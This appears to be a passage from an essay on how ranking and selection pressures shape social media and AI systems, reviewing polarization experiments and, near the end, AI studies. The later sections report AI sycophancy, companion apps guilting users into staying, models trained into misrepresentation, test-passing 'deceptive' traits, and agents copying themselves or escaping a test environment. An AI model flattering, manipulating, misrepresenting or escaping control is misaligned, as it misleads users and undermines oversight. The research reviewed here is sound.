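Code helps in one respect, because it can show what the system rewards. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the new system still multiplies the predicted probability of each response by a weight and adds up the results, but in the weights published in August 2026 a reply is worth 5.0, down from 13.5. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, which was worth 0.5.

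Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking a political insult and a 3% chance of replying. Under the old weights, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185 and the insult scores 0.425. If a reply is worth 5.0 and a like is still worth 0.5, the photo scores 0.10 and the insult 0.17. The insult still ranks higher, but its score falls from 2.3 times the photo's to 1.7 times. We might expect the new weights to reduce the advantage of divisive posts without removing it. This is only a guess, because the real formula has many more terms and the new model may predict replies differently. Someone would have to repeat the audit to find out.

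### Short-video platforms

TikTok is harder to audit because its main feed depends much less on whom a user follows, so the chronological feed is a poor comparison. Auditors can instead compare accounts that behave differently. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development had automated accounts watch videos according to different assigned interests. TikTok showed the accounts far more videos that matched their interests, typically within the first 200 videos, or less than two hours of viewing at half a minute per video. The variety of videos also declined over time.

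This shows that TikTok responds quickly to what people watch, but not whether they are glad about it, because the accounts had no preferences beyond their programmed interests. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. An auditor could compare that feed with the profiled one by asking real users about both, as Milli and colleagues did.

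Some evidence suggests that TikTok has political effects similar to those on X. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites audits reporting that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican during the 2024 US presidential race and that it rewarded divisive messages in the 2025 German election.

View counts can mislead. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) discusses an analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza in which the average pro-Palestinian video had nearly five times as many views as the average pro-Israeli one, but the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer views than the median pro-Israeli one. A few extremely popular videos can produce this pattern even if the algorithm doesn't favour ordinary pro-Palestinian videos.

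TikTok also ranks comments with an algorithm and offers no other order, so researchers can only compare what different accounts see. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that accounts saw nearly the same comments, but in a very different order on 25% of videos. Two people watching the same video may therefore form different ideas of what most viewers think.

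Results about TikTok also go out of date quickly. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier studies, many findings didn't reproduce or held only for a short time. Platforms change their software constantly, so an audit measures one system in one period, and anyone who wants to rely on it a year later should run it again. The paper also reported that there were still no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts.

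## Testing whether the rewards change collective outcomes

The audits of X are good evidence that ranking by engagement shows people more hostile political posts, but they don't establish that anyone becomes more hostile as a result. A user whose feed goes from 14 polarising posts in a hundred to 18 may scroll past the extra four, or may already dislike the other party as much as she ever will. To show that a ranking rule harms a society, researchers have to find a change in a *collective outcome*, a result for a group or society that no single user or firm decides, such as the level of political hostility.

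Most of the political experiments measure *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often ask people to rate each party's supporters from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations, though small, is therefore about as large as one year of that growth.

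### Paying people to leave

The simplest test is to pay some people to leave a platform and compare them with people who stay. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this with about 2,900 Facebook users in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). People who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported higher wellbeing but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and put a lower value on it. This is a reason for some caution about the campus valuations, since those students named their prices without first trying a break.

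The 2018 experiment's evidence that Facebook polarises its users is weaker, though people often cite it as proof. The index of polarisation included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Someone who is off Facebook for a month will see less news that favours her own side. Without that question, the effect on the index falls by about half and is no longer statistically significant. Affective polarisation fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

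The experiment before the 2020 presidential election was much larger. Meta's researchers worked on it with academics, who had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks. The rest got $25 to stay away for one week, so that both groups went through the same procedure and had similar reasons to finish the study. Some people logged in anyway, but the payment reduced the share who used the platform on a given day by about 83%.

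Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.062 to zero. Leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030, with an interval from a reduction of 0.064 to an increase of 0.003. Neither result was significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and Allcott and colleagues describe these effects as "precisely estimated and close to zero". But 0.031 is about as much as polarization grows nationally in a year and a half, which isn't obviously small for a few weeks without one app. The Facebook interval runs from zero to about three years of growth. The experiment therefore rules out large short-term effects, but not effects of the size we might reasonably have expected.

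Leaving Facebook also had drawbacks. People who left were worse at telling real recent news events from invented ones, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They may have become slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of people cast fraudulent ballots, but this effect was smaller and not statistically significant. They took less part in politics, mostly because they posted less and signed fewer online petitions, but their turnout hardly changed. Support for Donald Trump may have dropped a little, by an amount equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

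People who left Instagram spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, which is about half the 16 minutes a day that Instagram users in the control group spent on its mobile app. The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving Instagram while its rivals remain available, and provides little evidence about a world without social media. The participants were also unusual. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 of them ended up in the main sample.

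### Changing the feed with Meta's cooperation

Other teams in the same collaboration left people on the platforms and changed what they saw. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the election. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly, although the study was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations.

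A null result like this is hard to interpret because the feed got better in some ways and worse in others. If less incivility makes people slightly warmer towards opponents and more misinformation makes them slightly colder, the two effects could cancel out.

In an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Guess's team also removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds (summarised in Princeton SPIA, 2023). These people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. They knew less about the news as a result, but were no less polarised.

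*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea of the echo chamber, where people hear only from their own side. The median American user got about half of their Facebook content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and about 15% from the other side. For three months, the researchers ranked all content from like-minded sources lower for some of the 23,377 participants. This content then made up 36% of what those participants saw, compared with 54% in the control group.

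Participants' feeds became more civil, but most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, and participants reacted more often to the like-minded posts that remained. None of eight political attitudes changed measurably. The paper's general claim is that the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where 0.12 equals nearly six years of the national trend. The estimate for affective polarization was much more precise, with an interval of about 0.03 standard deviations on either side.

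One reason for the null result may be that there was little politics to remove. Explicitly political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Some of them saw no political ads for the six weeks before the election, and this did not change their knowledge, polarization or turnout.

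The control groups also pose a problem. After the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta was changing the ranked feed while Guess's team was comparing it with the chronological feed. Guess's team had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlaps with the experiment.

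If the emergency changes caused that whole drop and were in force throughout, an ordinary ranked feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). This figure is rough because the periods overlap only partly and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The experiment on like-minded sources ran on the same dates, so its control feed changed too. This criticism applies less to the deactivation experiment, because its treatment ended just before the emergency period.

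### Moving hostile posts on X

None of the 2020 experiments singled out hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did, without X's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the preprint of a study that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited American users whose feeds had at least 5% political content and asked them to install a browser extension. When participants opened their ranked feed, the extension sent it to the researchers' server, where a language model picked out the political posts. The model checked each one for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

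After three days without changes, the extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of one group for a week and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

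The effects are nearly the same size, although exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in one experiment and rose by only 23% in the other. Adding a few hostile posts may have as large an effect as removing many, but the intervals are so wide that the similarity could easily be due to chance. The emotional effects also faded quickly. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment.

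### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023 and also asked about their political views. Of the 4,965 participants, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed. Those of them who moved to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among participants who had been using the ranked feed, moving to the chronological one had no detectable effect on these views.

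This is probably because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. If so, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off, like the one Guess's team ran, can miss effects the algorithm has already had. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but an unmeasured trait could still make such people react differently. The shift also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely affected.

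Even with this mechanism, the evidence doesn't support the claim about polarization, because switching the algorithm *on* had no effect on polarization either. X's feed seems to have changed some people's opinions without making them dislike the other party more. Whether that is a harm depends on what one thinks of those opinions, or of a company's software influencing them when nobody decided that it should.

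The table gives the estimates for affective polarization. A minus sign means less polarization.

| Change | People | Length | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 | −0.031 SD | −0.062 to 0.000 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 | −0.030 SD | −0.064 to 0.003 |
| Chronological feed on Facebook, 2020 | about 23,000 | 3 months | not significant | about ±0.03 SD |
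| Fewer like-minded sources, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | not significant | about ±0.03 SD |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, 2024 | 727 | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts on X, 2024 | 529 | 1 week | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party | 0.17 to 4.79 |
| X's ranked feed switched on, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | −0.004 SD | about −0.04 to 0.03 |
| X's ranked feed switched off, 2023 | 3,759 | 7 weeks | 0.002 SD | about ±0.03 |

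The last two rows use an index that also includes partisanship, and their intervals follow from the published p-values.

These results conflict less than the headlines about them do. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.11 degrees with three years of the US trend, so the interval around their estimate is roughly 0.2 to 5.8 years. The interval for leaving Facebook was zero to three years. The comparison is loose because the two experiments use different measures, but the intervals overlap, so the same true effect could have produced both results.

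A similar calculation helps explain the null result for X's feed. Removing 91% of hostile posts cut almost 10 posts from every hundred. In the later audit with software accounts, X's ranked feed had about 4.5 more polarising posts per hundred than the chronological one. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts, switching feeds should change polarisation by about as much as the trend does in 1.4 years, or 0.03 standard deviations. That is at the edge of what the trial by Gauthier and colleagues could distinguish from zero. Hostile posts could therefore make people colder towards the other party even if the usual difference between feeds has too small an effect for most trials to detect.

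### Wellbeing

Leaving a platform seems to make adults slightly happier on average. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports on the 2020 experiment, in which leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram gain seemed to come mainly from women under 25. Changing the feed may matter less, since moving between X's two feeds had no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction.

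Facebook's arrival at American colleges gives a different kind of evidence because it affected whole campuses. Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that hadn't. Suppose a depression score rises by 3 points at a college where Facebook arrives and by 1 point at a college without it. The estimated effect is 2 points, assuming the scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges.

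"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Its evidence suggests that the cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. Engagement-based ranking can't explain the effect, because Facebook reached these colleges before it launched its News Feed in September 2006. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm a community's mental health, but it tested an earlier design than the one that now dominates.

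Researchers still disagree about how much smartphones and social media harm adolescents' mental health. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that they caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a *Nature* review that most of the evidence is correlational and that teenagers who are already struggling may use social media more.

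Studies that follow the same children for years can check which change comes first, but two large recent ones disagree. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above her own average, her depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, while higher symptoms didn't predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 in Greater Manchester and found no sign that heavier use led to more symptoms later. Neither study could rule out a third cause, such as trouble at home.

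Experiments haven't settled the question either. In a 2024 review of 27 experiments, Christopher Ferguson found that the average effect of social media on mental health was close to zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch object that the review mixes day-long breaks from social media with breaks of several weeks, and that the longer ones tend to help. In any case, most participants in such experiments are young adults.

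The average effect of one teenager's hours online is probably small. But Haidt's argument is largely about groups. He thinks social media changed how teenagers spend time together, including those who hardly use it. If he is right, comparing heavy users with light users in the same school would miss much of the harm, because the light users are affected too.

### What trials on individuals miss

The same problem affects the political experiments. Suppose that a person's hostility depends on her own feed and on how hostile the people around her are:

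h = ax + sH

Here h is the change in her hostility, x is the change in her feed, H is the average change in the hostility of the people around her, a is the direct effect of the feed, and s is how strongly she follows others. A trial changes the feeds of a few thousand people scattered over a large country, so H stays at about zero and the trial measures a. If everybody's feed changes by the same amount, h and H are equal, and solving the equation gives

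H = ax/(1 − s)

If the direct effect is 0.03 standard deviations, changing everybody's feed has an effect of 0.06 when s is 0.5 and 0.15 when s is 0.8. The larger effect equals about seven years of the national trend. A trial that randomises scattered individuals can't estimate s, however many people take part.

The equation also leaves out the producers of posts. They have little reason to adapt to a trial that affects only a few of their readers, just as they had little reason to adapt to Facebook's A/B tests. Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment, noting that eliminating a platform could change what news organisations cover as well as what users read.

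The small wellbeing gains in trials where individuals deactivate their accounts could understate what people would gain by leaving together. Someone who leaves Instagram while her friends stay also misses out, and the campus valuations suggest that this loss is large.

Many participants had used these platforms for years before the experiments began, and a few weeks may not undo the effects of that use. The 2020 trials also took place in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when people were hearing about politics from many other sources.

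### How trials can overstate the effect of a lasting change

An effect found in a short trial may not grow or last. If hostile posts cooled people's feelings by 2.11 degrees every week, the drop over a year would exceed the entire 100-degree scale. The effect must therefore level off or fade at some point, and a one-week trial can't show when. Piccardi and colleagues also selected people with political feeds and ran their trial in an election summer, so the average user in an ordinary year would probably respond less.

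Authors could also work around a permanent rule. During the trial, they didn't know that a language model was judging their posts. If X demoted contemptuous posts for everybody, some authors would become more civil, but others would learn to express contempt in words that the model misses. Users who enjoy a fight might move to another platform. They had no reason to do so during the trial, because only their own feeds were different and the researchers had asked them to use X every day.

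Some individual gains also disappear when everyone makes the same change. A student who quits TikTok before an exam may study more and overtake her classmates. If they all quit, they may all learn more, but they can't all move up in the class ranking.

Long-run trends are a rough check on claims about society as a whole. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that between 1996 and 2012, polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. This comparison is imperfect, because television and politicians may pass on what spreads online to people who are never online themselves. In their later comparison of a dozen countries, affective polarization rose in some and fell in others. American polarization had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Social media is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the whole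 rise, although it may have contributed to the recent part.

### Choosing a design

The best test of a collective outcome would randomise whole schools, towns or regions and run for at least a year. Researchers can rarely do this, so they have to combine designs with different weaknesses.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of a feed | Which posts a ranking rule favours | Whether those posts change anyone |
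| Paying individuals to leave | The short-term effect of one platform, given that others stay on it and rivals remain available | Which feature causes the effect, or what would happen if everyone left |
| Changing feeds with the firm's help | Small average effects of a specific change, with good records of what people saw | Effects of earlier exposure, or a comparison with normal ranking if the firm changes its algorithm during the trial |
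| Reranking through a browser extension | The effect of one kind of post, without the firm's permission | How producers would respond to a permanent rule, or how long the effect lasts |
| Switching a ranked feed on and off | Whether exposure leaves effects that switching off doesn't reverse | Which posts caused the change, or how people who chose the other setting would have reacted |
| Staggered arrival in whole communities | Effects that include people's influence on one another | Effects of newer designs, or any effect at all if the communities were already changing differently |
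| Following the same people for years | Whether heavier use comes before worse outcomes | Whether a third factor caused both, or whether light users suffer too |
| Comparing groups and countries over decades | Whether a platform could plausibly explain most of a large trend | Small contributions, or which of many simultaneous changes mattered |

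## Detecting the pressure early: AI assistants and agents

Users and publishers complained within months of Facebook's 2018 ranking change, but by the time outsiders could study its effects, the company and the people who posted there had adapted to it. To catch such a pressure sooner, we have to study a technology before its users' habits and firms' business models settle. AI assistants (which answer questions and hold conversations) and AI agents (which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) are good candidates. Firms already choose among versions of them by user ratings, test scores and cost, and some parts of a successful version are just text that anyone can copy in seconds.

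### A market that pays for short answers

Pilgrim and colleagues built a simple market to see whether AI agents would evolve in it. All 20 agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but each had a different *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. They started with 1,000 units. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the rewriter knew what the market paid for, and the agents got no feedback, so none of them could have been scheming.

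In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length didn't matter. In the brevity market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each *token* (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote cost 1 unit. At the start the two markets were about equally harsh. The agents got 37% of their answers right, so the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market (100 − 0.63 × 500). In the brevity market it wrote about 309 tokens a round and lost about 209 units (100 − 309). At either rate, it would have gone bankrupt in the fifth round.

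A third condition, the neutral baseline, had no payments. Each round, the experiment removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also chosen at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds for each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts (of 20) with descendants at the end |
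|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pays | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Brevity pays | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, where nothing was at stake. The market added about 27 points by comparison, and without the neutral runs we would have credited it with the whole rise. Accuracy may have risen in the neutral runs because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, or by chance, since ten runs are too few to be sure. In the brevity market, selection worked against this apparent tendency to elaborate, and accuracy ended 57 points lower than in the neutral runs.

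Accuracy fell as responses got shorter because language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral runs, so the market didn't create it. Anyone who read the surviving prompts in the brevity market would have seen the problem, because they contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

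Customers in the brevity market pay for any answer, right or wrong. Few people would buy arithmetic that way, but the market resembles work that nobody checks, such as summarizing a long report for someone who never opens it. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields nobody verifies the output. But they used one model and one kind of problem, tuned some settings in a pilot, and priced only one trait at a time. A market that charged for both tokens and mistakes might well have produced agents that were brief and accurate. The experiment shows that selection can ruin a trait that nobody priced and that the conditions for this are easy to create, but it doesn't show how common those conditions are.

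### Training models to win an audience

In the arithmetic market, selection changed only the prompts, but in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) it changed the models themselves. El and Zou had two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts they were given. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people had said about the two versions.

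The most quoted result is that social media posts became 7.5% more engaging while disinformation rose by 188.6%. This result is for Qwen trained with text feedback. Its disinformation rate rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test of 1,024 articles. The same training reduced Llama's rate from 7.78% to 5.53%, which was still higher than Qwen's rate after training.

"Disinformation" here also has a narrower meaning than usual. Another model, GPT-4o, checked whether a post contained any number that wasn't in the article. In one case, an article said that a bombing had killed at least 78 people and the post said 80. The check should catch that mistake, but it would also flag a correct figure that the model that wrote the post remembered from elsewhere.

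GPT-4o-mini played all the simulated people. Some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country. The table shows the average change in each behaviour across both models and both training methods.

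| Behaviour | Characters with biographies | Characters with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | +10% | +19% |
| New numbers in campaign statements | +25% | 0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | +22% | −6% |
| New numbers in posts | +71% | +9% |

Only misrepresentation and populist language rose clearly with both audiences. El and Zou count populism as misaligned because it oversimplifies issues and sets people against each other. But they check for it by looking for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and some voters would say that a candidate who uses them is right.

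A bigger weakness is that El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on versions picked at random, so we can't tell how much of the change came from selecting winners and how much came from training a model on its own writing. With the simpler training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model's win rate against the untrained one was only 0.08 percentage points above an even split. That gain is so small that it is hard to attribute the rise in misrepresentation to competitive success.

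The strongest part of the study is a test with real people. They preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to what the simulation had predicted. Nobody told them which pitches were inaccurate, though, and the study did not test social media posts or campaign statements on people. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on what they already know and punish a writer who makes things up. They also report that OpenAI's training service rejected their election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

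### Flattery outside the laboratory

The best-known case in a real product involves *sycophancy*, flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version praised terrible ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so it relied on the good test results and released the new version.

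Facebook had relied on its numbers in much the same way in 2018, but it took years to reverse its decision, while OpenAI took days. The flattery was so crude that people shared examples widely online, and the old version was still available to restore. A model only slightly more flattering than the old one might have stayed in use. The case is weaker evidence about competition than about ratings, because OpenAI may have made an engineering mistake that would have happened even without rivals.

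Experiments suggest that people like being flattered by AI even when it does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again. If a firm keeps whichever version of a model gets the best ratings, a flattering one has an advantage.

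Makers of companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six such apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies tried to make users stay, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments, replies like these made people write up to 14 times as much after their goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Judged by conversation length alone, the replies would have looked successful. But one of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, never used such replies, and the pushiest ones also made people more inclined to quit the app. This market therefore creates pressure both for and against manipulative replies, and the experiments were too short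 to show which is stronger.

Some demand for a warm assistant is surely genuine. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers. Some of them may have depended on the model in a way they would later regret, and others may just have found it pleasant to talk to, but thumbs-up ratings can't distinguish the two groups.

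### Selecting models by their test scores

Developers also select among models before any user sees them, by testing whether they behave well. Eicher (2026) simulates this selection over many generations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does in the world. Models with higher test scores are more likely to leave descendants. Eicher calls a belief *deceptive* if it looks good on the test but does harm; the term does not imply any intention to deceive.

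Let ρ be the correlation between looking good and doing good. If both numbers follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% if the test is useless (ρ = 0), about 17% if ρ is 0.5, and about 10% if ρ is 0.8. Selection then removes beliefs that look bad, whether or not they do harm, so the deceptive ones can become a larger share of those left. Their share ended at about 35% with a useless test and fell to zero with a perfect one.

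Eicher also tried several ways of improving the tests. Replacing old questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the average good that the models did. Making the evaluator better at recognising harm cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' test scores, and a firm might not accept lower scores. Combining both changes with random changes in beliefs between generations worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points without lowering test scores.

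These beliefs are pairs of random numbers and the simulation contains no AI system, so it can't be used to estimate how many harmful habits pass the tests that firms use today. It does suggest that ρ matters more than how strictly a firm selects. In the basic version, making selection fifteen times stronger barely changed the final share of deceptive beliefs. To find out ρ, a firm has to compare its test results with what its models do after release.

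### Are AI systems bred or wild?

Some researchers think these examples are the start of something much more dangerous. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* shows that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, and also argues that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or will return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either would be true between humans and AIs that surpass them, so he expects the AIs that look after themselves to win.

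In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but think the conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. They follow Godfrey-Smith in treating evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit traits from a few parents, with small, undirected changes. AI engineers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. Changes would still be directed if AIs did the engineering. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) points out that DNA mutations are random, while an AI that designs its successor will strongly influence the direction of change.

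Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. According to Human Progress, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Dogs are mostly friendly because breeders don't breed from dogs that bite. When breeders want aggressive dogs, as with some pit bulls, they can produce those too. On this view, AI systems will have the traits their human breeders want, unless the systems "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

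In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw nearly the same distinction, between a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the goals and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens in an open environment without them. They are much less confident that breeders will stay in control. Their argument, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises, is about correlated traits. Breeding AI systems for intelligence also makes them better at deceiving people and getting around their controls, whereas breeding sheep for better wool doesn't make them better at getting out of the field. Incomplete control makes the problem worse because the systems that get past it go on to multiply, as bacteria that survive antibiotics do.

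This argument depends on whether more capable models are harder or easier to control, which nobody has measured properly. More capable models might also be better at understanding and following instructions, in which case selection for intelligence would make them easier to control. They could also both behave better on ordinary tasks and deceive more skilfully on rare ones.

The two sides continued the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Boudry thought the three scientists had overstated how close we are to the dangerous scenario. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can only observe how it behaves, so they will miss rare disasters. A rough calculation supports them: if a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a firm that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of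 seeing nothing wrong. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, and others in which models broke into other computers to copy themselves.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. He also denies that a language model can deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings is more likely to survive and reproduce if the trick works, but fooling a user doesn't affect a deployed model's future. One of his readers objected that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a serious loss of control, but evolution would also require the agents to leave varied copies of themselves, some of which did better than others.

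Boudry seems right that today's AI systems are domesticated, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. His point about the moth holds for a single copy of a model but not for the process that produces the next one, because user ratings influence which habits training strengthens and which version a firm releases. If flattery earns good ratings, later versions will flatter more, although no model wants anything. The feedback was more direct in the arithmetic market, where a prompt that made money left descendants.

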